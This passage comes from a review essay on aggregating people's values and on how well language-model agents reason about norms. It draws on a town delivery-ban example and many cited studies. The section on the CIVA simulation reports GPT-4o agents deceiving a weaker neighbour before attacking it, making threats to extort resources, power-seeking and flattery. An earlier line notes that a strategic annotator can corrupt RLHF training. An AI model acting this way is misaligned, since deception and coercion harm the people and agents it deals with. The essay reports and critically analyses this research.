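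A council could instead maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. If the four friends always share, they average 4.4, but the first friend gets only 1. If everybody must average at least 3 over many trips, the best plan is to share on two trips out of three, which gives the first friend exactly 3 and lowers the group's average to 4.1. This protects people according to how badly they fare, regardless of how unusual their values are. It assumes that a 3 means the same for every friend and that the decision can vary from trip to trip. A night ban could apply on four nights out of six, but that would hardly solve the nurse's problem.

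### Misreporting

Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change an egalitarian consensus. Suppose the second friend, whose true weight for safety is 0.6, claims a weight of 1:

| Rule | Honest result | Result after the false report |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| p = 2 | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| p = ∞ | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With p = ∞, he gets exactly what he wants. The median doesn't move, because it depends only on how many people are above and below it. But it has other drawbacks, which *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) examines for budgets. If 100 voters want all the money for one school and 99 want it for another, minimising the sum of the gaps gives everything to the first. With three or more shares, separate medians also may not add up to 100%.

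Freeman and colleagues solve both problems by adding "phantom" votes and moving them until the medians add up to the whole budget. In the school example, the first school then gets 100/199 of the money, just over half. Voters can't gain by lying, but the outcome may not be Pareto-optimal, meaning another division could be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Freeman and colleagues prove that no proportional method of this type can guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome.

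The guarantee against lying also assumes that voters judge a budget by adding up its differences from their ideal, but most of Amster and colleagues' participants did not. With two alternatives, the guarantee requires only that voters like a result less the further it is from their ideal, so it is more likely to hold.

Other rules resist misreporting more generally. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that people can't gain by lying if the group votes on each decision separately or follows the values of one member chosen at random. With separate votes, the friends always share, by three to one. With the random method, the first friend has a one in four chance of getting the car. Exaggeration doesn't help under either rule because both ignore how strongly people feel. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that one strategic annotator can almost arbitrarily degrade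 a model trained by existing methods, which don't guard against misreporting, and that guarding against it reduces performance.

People don't always exploit a rule that rewards lying. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) cites findings that voters were often sincere under one such rule but mostly reported extremes under another. A council could therefore reasonably use the mean for a low-stakes survey, but it should avoid p = ∞ for anything people might want to influence.

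### Values that resist trade-offs

All these methods except the separate votes and the random choice allow a large enough gain in one value, or for enough people, to outweigh a loss in another value or to other people. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a serious argument for allowing this, John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It shows that if a group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Someone who thinks that no gain in convenience could justify even a tiny risk to a life rejects one of those axioms, so the theorem gives them no reason to accept the sum.

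Representing such a conviction with a very large number doesn't work well. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) studies how to aggregate ethical theories and gives an example in which a duty-based theory scores actions at −10,000. Even with a weight of 1%, that theory contributes −100 to the total and outweighs any theory whose scores run from 1 to 7. Limiting everyone to the same scale prevents this, but then a prohibition that someone considers absolute counts as an ordinary dislike.

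As with norms that would harm minorities, it is better to exclude some options before aggregating preferences. *Position* (2026) argues that AI developers should set a non-negotiable floor first and accept that this rules out many actual human preferences. For example, the town could decide that no delivery rule may delay urgent medicine, and then aggregate residents' views on the rest. People will disagree about what the floor should include, and an aggregation formula can't settle that because its result depends on which options remain.

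### Negotiation and deliberation

Tzeng and Dignum call aggregation "fundamentally a normative and social choice problem, not merely an optimization problem". They want AI systems to help people negotiate, as in their example of a city's land-use plan. Negotiators can trade across issues and invent new options, such as a depot outside the centre where the baker could collect his flour. But the outcome depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. The first friend, who can drive alone, has little reason to concede. An aggregation rule that gives everyone equal influence protects people who have no such alternative.

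Deliberation aims to change what people think as well as what they will accept. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that it encourages voluntary compromise and needs no data on people's values in advance, so a small town could convene a citizens' panel instead of paying for surveys. But panels are slow and prone to groupthink and polarisation, and another panel might reach a different conclusion, whereas an aggregation formula always gives the same output for the same input. The Delphi method combines deliberation with aggregation. Experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds, and someone then aggregates their final answers.

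Discussion can also make aggregation easier even if people still disagree. Residents might end up agreeing only that they need to decide when the ban should start. Each would probably have a favourite hour and like other hours less the further they are from it. Then the median of these favourites would win or tie a majority vote against any alternative, and nobody could move it closer to their own favourite by exaggerating. Discussion would also reveal whether residents mean the same thing by "quiet", which no formula for combining weights can do.

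A community can give deliberating groups and individual voters a formal say in the same decision, as *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) shows with a real budget of 380,000 Swiss francs. The method that combined the groups' decisions with individual votes funded 43 projects. Funding the highest-scoring projects until the money ran out would have paid for 35 using the votes alone and 33 using the groups' decisions alone. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of deliberation, because the combined method also used a proportional rule that spread the money over cheaper projects.

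## How well do language-model agents reason about norms and act on values?

Once the council has settled on a ban, the software in the vans has to follow it. Most of the agents described so far need somebody to rewrite the ban as rules, properties or rewards first. An agent built on a large language model can take the ban as the council worded it, along with an instruction such as "residents' sleep matters more than speed". This saves a lot of work but doesn't guarantee consistent decisions. A rule-based program will make the same decision whenever the circumstances are the same, whereas a language model may answer differently when somebody rewords the rule or adds an irrelevant detail.

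### A proposal from 2024

*Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) sets out an early plan for agents that use language models to reason about norms. Language researchers had already trained models to judge conduct described in text, but multi-agent researchers had not used those models in agents' decisions. The plan has three parts. Norm discovery identifies a society's norms, norm reasoning works out which of them apply and whether somebody has broken one, and norm conformance selects an action that complies.

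In their example, a small child asks a care robot called Rosie for a large pair of scissors. Rosie queries a language model to check whether fetching them would violate a norm. The model returns two violations, so Rosie requests an alternative and gets safety scissors, with the mother's consent. Rosie then stores the more specific norms it has learned so that it doesn't have to query the model again. This saves time, but if the model's first judgement is wrong, Rosie will keep repeating the mistake.

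Early versions of parts of the plan already existed. Savarimuthu and colleagues cite a pilot study on detecting norm violations, a simulation in which norms emerged among language-model agents, and an attempt to extract norms from business contracts with ChatGPT. Later researchers tested norm reasoning more thoroughly by giving models rules and asking what follows from them.

### Inferences about obligation

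Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared reasoning about obligation and permission with reasoning about certainty and possibility. The two have much the same logical form: "obligatory" corresponds to "certain" and "permitted" to "possible". A model reads one or two premises and says whether a conclusion follows. Here is one valid inference from the benchmark and one invalid one, slightly reworded:

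- Valid: Every first-year student has to hand in assignments. Mia doesn't have to. So Mia isn't in her first year.
- Invalid: If Mia is in her first year, she has to hand in assignments. She isn't in her first year. So she doesn't have to.

The second fails because another rule might require assignments from older students too. The table shows accuracy on the simpler problems, which have a single premise. "With examples" means the instructions included a solved problem for each pattern of inference.

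| Model | Obligation | Obligation, with examples | Certainty | Certainty, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 81% | 92% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 73% | 76% | 87% |

Psychologists have found that people reason better about rules of conduct than about abstract rules. When given no examples, every model tested did worse on problems about obligation than on problems about certainty. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the obligation problems include three patterns with "or" that the certainty problems lack. On problems with two premises, GPT-4o did better on obligation than on certainty (78% against 63%).

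Some of the recorded errors are also debatable. Standard deontic logic allows the inference from "You must post the letter" to "You must post the letter ...". The benchmark counts this inference as invalid because people find it absurd, so a model that follows standard deontic logic loses points. In another problem, GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". The expected answer was that it does, since whatever is obligatory is permitted. GPT-4o's answer seems better, because "can choose to" suggests that you may also choose not to.

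The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse, because they treated two logically equivalent inferences differently. They tended to accept that something not permitted is not obligatory, yet often rejected the step from "obligatory" to "permitted". Like people, they also let the plausibility of a statement affect their judgement of the logic. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the statements fitted common sense, but only 72% of the time when they contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". The paper presents Phi-4 as an exception that did best on implausible statements, but Phi-4's two figures are probably swapped, because they match its overall score only when reversed.

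All five models date from 2024, and some of these weaknesses have since lessened. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) used a classic four-card puzzle. The rule might be that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled, and the cards read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The solver must pick which cards to turn over to check for a violation, and the right ones are "blood" and "no gloves". When the rule is arbitrary, such as one linking odd numbers to capital letters, fewer than 10% of people choose correctly.

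Three of the four models trained for step-by-step reasoning, all released in 2025, scored between 97.5% and 100% on rules of obligation, compared with 52.5% to 70% on arbitrary rules. The fourth model, and smaller models without such training, still made many mistakes, often picking the cards whose words appeared in the rule and overlooking a "not". These results show that trouble with negation and obligation is not a fixed limit of language models, but they come from a different test with different models, so they don't show that every earlier error has gone.

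### The effect of "must" and "should"

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether models recognise obligations by their meaning or by particular words. They took sentences about everyday situations that involve no duty, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked the models whether each sentence expressed an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as obligations when they lacked such a word and 98% when they had one. Across the models tested, the rate with these words ranged from 54% to 98%.

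People respond to the words too, but less strongly. The table shows average ratings from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation).

| Sentences | People, without and with the words | GPT-4o, without and with the words |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations | 1.90 and 3.33 | 0.10 and 4.90 |
| Situations involving a duty | 3.11 and 4.17 | 0.30 and 4.95 |

The basic question Park and colleagues asked was whether a sentence was "deontic", and a linguist could fairly apply that term to any statement of what you should do. But the bias persisted when they asked whether the sentence required compliance in all cases, which advice to take an umbrella when it rains clearly doesn't.

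The second row of the table matters just as much, because GPT-4o rarely identified duties that people recognised without a word such as "should". A van's agent with this bias might treat a colleague's tip that it "should try the ring road" as an order and give too little weight to a sign reading "Centre closed to vans at night". Park and colleagues report that combining solved examples with explicit reasoning reduces the bias. Their models also date from 2024, and the card puzzle can't show whether newer models have overcome the bias, because the obligations in its rules are explicit.

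Models show nearly the opposite tendency in their own writing. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared text by people and models in several genres, including advice from eleven models. Models used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people did, but used more formal expressions such as "cannot" at least as often. An agent could therefore read too much obligation into a resident's message and convey too little in its reply. This is conjecture, because Hart and colleagues counted words without judging their meaning in context.

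### Applying a real rulebook

Real rules are longer than the ones in puzzles, and they refer to definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the text. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require applying US tax law, housing law, immigration rules and airline baggage policies. A model can answer directly, or it can translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and use a solver to compute the answer. The translation produces a program that a person can inspect.

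On the hardest tax calculations, the best result was 44%. On baggage fees, GPT-5.2 got 30% right when it answered directly, 2.5% when it wrote a program without examples, and 78% when it had example programs to follow. The examples showed what kind of program to write but left the policy unchanged, so the language of the rules was not the only obstacle. Dou and colleagues chose these tasks for their difficulty, and there were only 35 hard tax calculations, so the scores don't indicate how often a model would get an ordinary tax return wrong.

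The 44% figure was out of date two months later. In *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), agents could search the law as a file and run code to do the arithmetic.

| Model | Hard tax calculations, law in the prompt | With search and code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |

The tools helped the stronger models and hurt the weaker ones, which often generated far more text to reach wrong answers. Part of the weaker models' drop may be due to slowness, because attempts over ten minutes counted as wrong. GPT-5.2 ran with its extended reasoning turned off, so 60% probably understates what it could do, and stronger models have appeared since.

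This covers one part of the 2024 plan fairly well, since an agent given a written rulebook can find the relevant norm and often apply it correctly. The tests don't require the agent to discover unwritten norms, as Rosie might, or to follow a rule when breaking it would finish the task faster.

### Reading values from actions

A model can answer a questionnaire about its values, but a delivery company needs to know what its agent will do when two values conflict. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, built 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments to find out. The tasks cover 28 psychological inventories, including Schwartz's. Each test works as follows:

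1. The agent receives an ordinary job and a set of tools. Doing the job involves a conflict between two values, which the instructions do not point out.
2. Psychologists have checked two reference solutions in advance, one favouring each value. Each solution has checkpoints, which are observable actions that distinguish it from the other.
3. A language model compares the agent's actions with the checkpoints and scores each one 0, 1 or 2.
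4. The weighted average of the scores for a value, rescaled, is the agent's adherence to that value. An agent that scores 2 and 1 on two equally weighted checkpoints gets three quarters of the maximum.

A separate calculation uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank the values, based on which one the agent favours in each conflict. The same model was also used to learn values from pairs of car trips.

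Dong and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the models had broadly similar profiles. Among Schwartz's values, security, self-direction and universalism scored highest on average, while hedonism, stimulation and benevolence scored lowest. Among the moral foundations, loyalty scored highest (8.0) and purity lowest (5.0).

The similarity between models is partly an effect of the method. Every task sets two values against each other, so an agent that gains on one tends to lose on the other, and its average stays near the middle. Each model's average over the five moral foundations fell between 5.9 and 6.3, but individual scores varied much more. Grok 4.20 scored 7.8 for authority and 3.3 for purity, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.1 and 8.4. The tasks may also favour some values over others. In Schwartz's theory, benevolence includes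 loyalty to people one is close to, yet benevolence came near the bottom of his list while family loyalty came top of another inventory. If the tasks make loyalty easy to act on and benevolence hard, all 14 models would favour the same values without sharing any deeper priority.

### The program around the model

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and working instructions. Changing only the harness changed the values that Dong and colleagues measured. Conformity ranked seventh for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simple harness and second in OpenClaw, a popular open-source one. The Codex harness lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 6.0 to 3.3 and raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.2 to 7.7. In about three quarters of the comparisons, a model's highest and lowest scores across four harnesses differed by more than one point. Some of that spread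 would occur by chance, because the highest of four noisy scores always exceeds the lowest, but chance is less likely to explain a change of four or five ranks.

Dong and colleagues also tried to give three models a chosen ranking of the five moral foundations. With an instruction in the prompt, the models put an average of 1.3 foundations in exactly the right place. Random ordering would average one, so the instruction achieved little by this measure. With a "skill", a set of instructions embedded in the harness, the average was 3.7, and GPT-5.4 produced the whole ranking correctly. The comparison somewhat favors skills, because they took each model's best result from three harnesses but gave the prompt one attempt in a different, simpler harness.

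Approving a model therefore isn't enough for the town, because two delivery companies could use the same model in different harnesses and end up with vans that treat the nurse's sleep differently.

### Do stated and enacted values agree?

Language-model agents do not reliably reason about norms or act on values. Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats. They also offer a theorem in support, but it shows little more than that the priorities match when a model responds the same way in both.

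A comparison across studies provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On a Schwartz questionnaire, GPT-4o scored 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence, second only to self-direction. When the 14 newer models had to act, benevolence ranked third from last among the values.

Models' answers and choices sometimes match, however. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between two options in 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit. The models consistently favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. For GPT-4o, one of the three, this fits the questionnaire results, where self-direction also ranked just above benevolence. But choosing between two options is closer to answering a question than to carrying out a job.

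### A community with prompted values

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when many agents with given values live together. In their simulation, called CIVA, 25 residents run by GPT-4o share three factories. Each day, a resident looks around, exchanges messages, acts and writes a short summary for its memory, which covers three days. It can work, explore, do nothing, spend resources to create a new resident, give resources away, propose merging two factories or attack another resident. Residents need about one unit of resources a day and die if they run out.

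A factory with capacity C and n workers produces

C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

and divides the output equally. With a capacity of 10, for example, six workers produce 5 units and get 0.83 each, while ten workers produce 7.7 and get 0.77 each. Zhang and colleagues wanted residents to have to gather in sufficient numbers without overcrowding. By this formula, though, every additional worker lowers the share of the others, however few there are. The factories' total capacity is 25 units, just enough for 25 residents, and they never quite reach it. A successful attack removes a rival and transfers its resources to the attacker, and a failed attack costs nothing. So the environment rewards aggression before anybody changes the residents' values.

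The researchers changed the residents' values with short prompts. For each of Schwartz's ten values, one prompt told residents to embrace it and another told them to reject it. They ran each condition three times, giving every resident the same prompt, and compared the population with that of an unprompted community.

| Prompt given to all residents | Effect on the population |
|---|---|
| Reject benevolence | Rapid collapse |
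| Reject security | Rapid collapse |
| Embrace power or stimulation | Lasting decline |
| Reject tradition | Brief boom, then stability |
| Embrace or reject conformity | Little change |

They also estimated how far the population could fall below its stable level before heading for collapse. An unprompted community could lose about 19 residents, but one without benevolence could lose only about 5. Rejecting power also reduced the margin, to about 11, so weakening a value that seems dangerous didn't always make the community safer.

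In smaller communities of 15, the researchers varied how many residents received a prompt. The outcome changed abruptly when about a quarter of the residents (roughly four) rejected benevolence. Elsewhere the paper puts this turning point nearer half. Both figures are uncertain because each setting was run only three times.

GPT-5 then read the logs and counted seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, betrayal, power-seeking and self-preservation. The more residents embraced power, the more deception and betrayal it found (a correlation of 0.87 for both). In a community that rejected benevolence, one resident identified a weaker neighbour, sent it reassuring messages to hide the planned attack, and then attacked. Another used threats to demand resources and attacked when its target refused. Surprisingly, benevolence correlated with more flattery and excessive agreement (0.79), and power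 correlated with more cooperation (0.67), perhaps because residents can cooperate to attack somebody.

### What can prompted agents show about deployed ones?

Zhang and colleagues describe the deception and aggression as emerging from values alone, without further instructions, but the prompts make that hard to accept. Residents who rejected benevolence were told to focus on their own advantage and disregard other people's well-being, and those who embraced power were told to pursue dominance and believe that strength determines survival. Attacking a weak neighbour is close to following these instructions. The deception is more interesting, because nobody told the residents to lie before attacking.

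The prompts for rejecting a value also do more than remove it. On the questionnaire, "reject benevolence" lowered GPT-4o's score for that value from 5.5 to 1.2, while "embrace benevolence" raised it only to 5.9. A community that rejects benevolence is therefore much further from GPT-4o's normal behaviour than one that embraces it. Some prompts also bring in other values, such as the one for rejecting power, which instructs residents to value equality and fairness. Schwartz places these under universalism. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't change one value without affecting others.

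CIVA checked its prompts by giving the model value questionnaires, and the scores moved as intended. But a model that has just read "You value power" will naturally agree that it values power. *Agent-ValueBench* gives a reason not to rely on such a check, because an agent's actions can differ from its questionnaire-style answers, and an instruction in the prompt may hardly change its priorities. The prompts in CIVA plainly did affect how the agents acted, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in another harness.

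The simulation is still useful as a stress test. It shows that a few sentences shared by every agent can decide whether a group survives, and that evaluating agents one at a time could miss this. This matters for companies that run many copies of an agent from one set of instructions. A second model, from Mistral, produced similar patterns, so the result isn't peculiar to GPT-4o. But the simulation doesn't measure how likely deployed agents are to deceive or attack each other, because the researchers chose both the values and the scarcity.

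It also has values but almost no norms. No rule forbids attacks and no authority punishes them, whereas the vans would be subject to a ban, with fines for their owners. Adding such a rule and a penalty would show whether purely self-interested residents comply, look for exceptions or learn to hide violations.

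## What would the two fields need in order to use each other's work?

The council can use language software to identify comments that appeal to security. A program that selects norms can't do much with that information, because it needs data on how much security matters to residents and how each action affects their security. The table compares what the two fields usually mean by a value.

| | Multi-agent systems | Natural language |
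|---|---|---|
| What a value applies to | An action, a state of the world or a norm | A sentence, an argument or a post |
| Form | A ranking, a weight or a function | A label, or a distribution over several values |
| Source | A designer, an expert or a survey | Annotators, or a model that has learned from them |
| Measure of success | An alignment score, a simulation or a proof | Agreement between annotators, and F1 |

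Multi-agent researchers don't agree on how to represent values. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner classified the representations in 57 articles. In 36, values are objects that an action can promote or demote. Twelve use functions that score a state or an action, and four use plain numbers (a few articles appear in two groups). Another four have no explicit representation of values. One of these describes a program that assigns school places using facts such as whether a pupil has a disability. Its designers wanted to promote equality, but nothing in the program represents equality, so the program couldn't use an "equality" label found in parents' letters.

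The two fields differ even more in how they measure success. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) measures alignment by what happens under a norm, while the F1 score used in language research measures only how well a program's labels match the annotators'.

### From a hundred comments to a norm

In the earlier litter example, a program can oblige people to clean up litter in their way, oblige them to clean up all the litter they see, or let them kick it aside. Suppose the town receives 100 comments, of which 60 appeal to civility and 40 to timeliness. If the program weights each value by its number of comments, civility gets 1.5 times the weight of timeliness. The narrower obligation, to clean up only litter in one's way, then scores 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.1. The other two norms score below zero, so the program selects the narrower obligation.

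Suppose a classifier counts the comments. It finds all the appeals to timeliness but only 80% of those to civility, so it counts 48 appeals to civility and 40 to timeliness, a ratio of 1.2. The obligation now scores 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.02, and the program selects no norm. The table adds two other hypothetical classifiers, and none of the three produces false positives.

| Classifier | Civility | Timeliness | Ratio | Average F1 | Norm selected |
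|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.00 | Clean up litter in the way |
| Misses a fifth of the civility comments | 48 | 40 | 1.2 | 0.94 | None |
| Misses two fifths of the civility comments | 36 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.88 | Litter may be kicked aside |
| Misses half the comments on each value | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.67 | Clean up litter in the way |

The classifier with the lowest F1 leads to the right norm because it misses both values equally often. The classifier with an F1 of 0.94, far above the 0.56 that won the 2023 competition, leads the town to the wrong norm. Language researchers who want others to use their labels to choose norms should therefore report recall for each value. They should also check how often their labels lead to the same norm as hand labels, which would require multi-agent researchers to tell them the thresholds for choosing a norm.

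### Does a mention measure importance?

Even a perfect classifier only counts how often people mention each value. Suppose 30 of the 60 people who appeal to civility add a concession, such as "I know it takes a minute". An annotator could reasonably label those comments with timeliness as well. Timeliness would then lead civility 70 to 60, and the program would let people kick litter aside, even though those 30 people had considered the lost time and still put civility first.

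Counting also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60 residents who mention civility care about it only slightly more than timeliness, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, while the other 40 give timeliness 0.9 and civility 0.1. The average weights are 0.37 for civility and 0.63 for timeliness, so the program would again let people kick litter aside. It isn't obvious that the average is fairer than the count, since most residents put civility first. But a program that turns mentions into weights uses the count as its aggregation method without disclosing that choice.

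There is little evidence on whether the values people mention reflect their priorities. In the energy consultation, adding people's choices to their written reasons improved the estimates of their values only slightly. McKinlay and colleagues think this might mean that people report different values in their justifications from those behind their choices, or that their reports are incomplete. Liscio, by contrast, gives priority to the justifications when the two conflict. Each view could be right for some people. Someone who chose a cheap policy and wrote only about nature may have been embarrassed to mention money, or may have thought that the cheap policy was also the greenest.

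To find out, researchers need to collect comments, choices and responses to actual norms from the same people. They could then test whether people who mention civility more often also give up more time for it, and whether they accept a rule that requires this. Such data would also meet a need that both reviews identify. Morgan and Wyner report a lack of realistic scenarios and data. McKinlay and colleagues found no standard test scenarios for comparing methods. They also criticise a scenario very similar to the litter example, in which an agent learns to throw rubbish towards a bin instead of into another agent's path, because it offers no real alternative that someone else could consider right. Comments from a real dispute would at least come from people who disagree.

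### From a label to a grounding

The program that chose the litter norm also needed judgements of how praiseworthy each action is, which labels don't provide. Suppose residents rate cleaning up litter in one's way at 0.6 for civility instead of 0.8. With the correct ratio of 1.5, the obligation's score falls from 0.1 to −0.05 and the program selects no norm, even though every comment has the right label.

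The comments often contain part of the missing information. Somebody who writes "I missed my bus because I carried a pizza box to the bin" names an action, a value and the direction of the effect, but the label "timeliness" records only the value. Ajmeri and colleagues call for frameworks that make norms and values "mutually legible". As a modest start, annotators could record the action, the circumstances and whether the action promotes or demotes the value. Norms also refer to actions and circumstances, so a program could match them to these annotations. Annotators often disagree about which values are present, so they would probably also disagree about how strong an effect is. It would be better to ask residents about strength directly.

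Each record also has to preserve what the community means by the value. Neither civility nor timeliness is among Schwartz's ten values. A classifier that uses his list might count civility under conformity, together with complaints about loud music and queue-jumping, and the council couldn't recover the comments about litter from the total. The meaning of "civility" may also vary between neighbourhoods, since residents of one may think it includes sweeping the pavement outside their doors while residents of another consider that the council's job. Keeping the residents' own term and a short definition beside the general label would avoid both problems. Tomea, a method described in Liscio's thesis, compares word lists to examine how far a language model has learned the different ways people express a moral value in different contexts. The town could use it to check whether its classifier has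 learned only one neighbourhood's way of talking about civility.

The fields also need a common vocabulary to find each other's research. Morgan and Wyner searched for "value-based reasoning" and "value-based argumentation", phrases that an article on labelling text might never use. McKinlay and colleagues suspect that value-alignment researchers overlook much of the research on constructing norms because it isn't called value alignment or doesn't use neural networks. They list contributions from twelve disciplines, including economics and neuroscience, but not linguistics.

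### How sure can the council be?

Most programs that select norms treat each weight as exact. If the 100 comments are a random sample of residents' views, the true share of civility could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, which puts the ratio between 1.0 and 2.3. By a rough calculation, there is about an 80% chance that the narrow obligation is the right choice, just under a 20% chance that no norm is right, and about a 2% chance that people should be free to kick litter aside. The town would need around 470 comments for the usual 95% range to exclude the threshold of 1.25.

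Uncertainty about the classifier can take less work to reduce. Suppose staff read comments until they have found 20 that appeal to civility, and the classifier had caught 16 of them. Its recall is then probably between 58% and 92%. Dividing its count of 48 by 92% gives about 52 civility comments, and there can't be more than 60 because the other 40 are about timeliness. The ratio of civility to timeliness comments among these 100 is therefore between 1.3 and 1.5, and the obligation stands throughout that range. An afternoon of reading would be enough to correct for the classifier's error, but the council would still learn nothing about the residents who never wrote in.

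In practice, each program would need to pass on a range as well as its best guess. A council that learned the obligation had an 80% chance of being right might still adopt it, perhaps for a trial period. If the council saw only "no norm", it wouldn't know how close the decision had been.

### Who should check the norm?

Tzeng and Dignum distinguish verification, which tests whether a system implements its specification, from validation, which tests whether its decisions agree with human values. The program would pass verification even if its counts were wrong, because "no norm" is the correct output at a ratio of 1.2. Only the residents could say that something had gone wrong.

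Such checks are rare. McKinlay and colleagues describe only two papers, among those they analysed, in which people explored or used a system to assess its alignment. One, by Sanneman and Shah, separated "feature alignment" from "policy alignment", which McKinlay and colleagues interpret as representing people's values appropriately and setting acceptable priorities among them. This suggests asking residents whether the program correctly represented what they meant by civility and, separately, whether it gave civility the right importance. A resident who answers yes to both could still reject the norm, for example because it is too hard to enforce.

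The council should also ask people who didn't comment. Tzeng and Dignum include vulnerable groups and everyone a decision affects among the people whose values may count. A wheelchair user may be unable to pick up the litter that blocks her way, so the obligation would burden her, and the 100 comments may not mention this. Simulating the missing residents with a language model would be a poor substitute for asking them. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) cites research showing that synthetic audiences don't necessarily reproduce the breadth of real people's preferences. It proposes an online experiment in which people try different AI dialogue partners before a town uses one in a real consultation.

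Checking has to continue after the council adopts the norm. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, researchers who used language models in their work kept diaries of when a model's behaviour didn't fit their values, then helped design ways to respond. Residents could keep similar notes about a new rule. Ajmeri and colleagues would look for repeated violations, since a single one may be noise, and for public objections, falling trust and emotional reactions to enforcement. They want such signals to prompt the organisation to identify the norm at fault, generate possible revisions, deliberate and implement one. For this they call on researchers in normative multi-agent systems, social choice, argumentation and mechanism design. They don't mention language researchers, although objections and emotional reactions mostly reach a council as text.

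### One theory of values or several?

Researchers who want closer cooperation disagree about what it should be based on. Tzeng and Dignum call for a comprehensive theory of how values depend on each other and change over time, and argue that computer scientists can't develop it alone. They would draw on philosophy for theories of value, on social science for evidence of how values and norms evolve, and on cognitive science for how people decide. The theory would have to explain, for example, why someone who drives to work in a storm, then skips a weekend car trip to make up for it, is still acting on environmental values. They consider Schwartz's theory too abstract to connect directly to behaviour.

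McKinlay and colleagues also want help from other disciplines, but they think designers should ask whether Schwartz's theory or another better suits each system's purpose. Morgan and Wyner's findings suggest that a theory helps little if researchers adopt only its labels. Many of the articles they reviewed cite Schwartz but use only some of his values, which loses the conflicts and compatibilities between them. Others never define "value".

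A single theory would make towns easier to compare, but it would have helped little in choosing a litter norm, because that choice depended on what residents meant by civility and how much time they would give up for it. It seems better to use local values for the decision and link them to a general list for comparison, as long as annotators can record that a local value has no good match. Otherwise, they would have to force "distrust", a value people derived from the energy comments, into a category where it doesn't belong.

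Researchers also disagree about whether designers should fix an agent's values in advance. McKinlay and colleagues think it safer to build in clearly defined values, because an agent that only tries to satisfy its stakeholders is flexible but unpredictable. Liscio objects that a fixed value system favours the powerful. A town could partly address both concerns by publishing a definition of each value, keeping the definitions fixed between scheduled reviews, and updating only the values' weights as residents' priorities change.

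### Joint projects so far

Consultations have brought the two fields closest together. Súdwest-Fryslân used Participatory Value Evaluation, which puts citizens in the position of a policymaker with targets and a limited budget. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes its use in planning the move away from natural gas heating. Participants chose between collective and individual heating, between sharing costs across neighbourhoods and having each pay its own, and between a small and a large budget for fitting the equipment into its surroundings. As they chose, the screen showed how their choices would affect household costs, inequality between neighbourhoods and the pleasantness of their own neighbourhood, and whether that neighbourhood would be free of gas by 2050. The survey also examined participants' values without any constraints, so researchers can compare what people say they value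 with what the same people choose under constraints. This provides much of the linked data that the litter example lacked, but it doesn't show whether people would obey a rule.

Most consultations produce only text. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025), a survey, lists platforms such as Decidim and CONSUL and reports that municipalities find it hard to turn contributions into action. Language researchers have used programs to extract the parts of arguments from consultations on a German airport and on urban transport. These programs help officials read the comments and could be a basis for recording which action each value refers to.

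Multi-agent researchers also worked on this problem. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) mentioned the growing interest in online participation and aimed to include as many norms as possible at low cost, with moral values as a further criterion. But its calculation started from a list of norms rather than from anything citizens had written.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues have come nearest to a complete chain with their groups of residents from the energy consultation. They ranked the policies for each group with TOPSIS, a standard method that favours options close to an ideal one. A multi-agent program thus used data from written reasons to produce a recommendation. But the municipality had already written the six policies, so the program did not select any obligations or prohibitions. It also received one estimate per resident, with no indication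 of how reliable each was.

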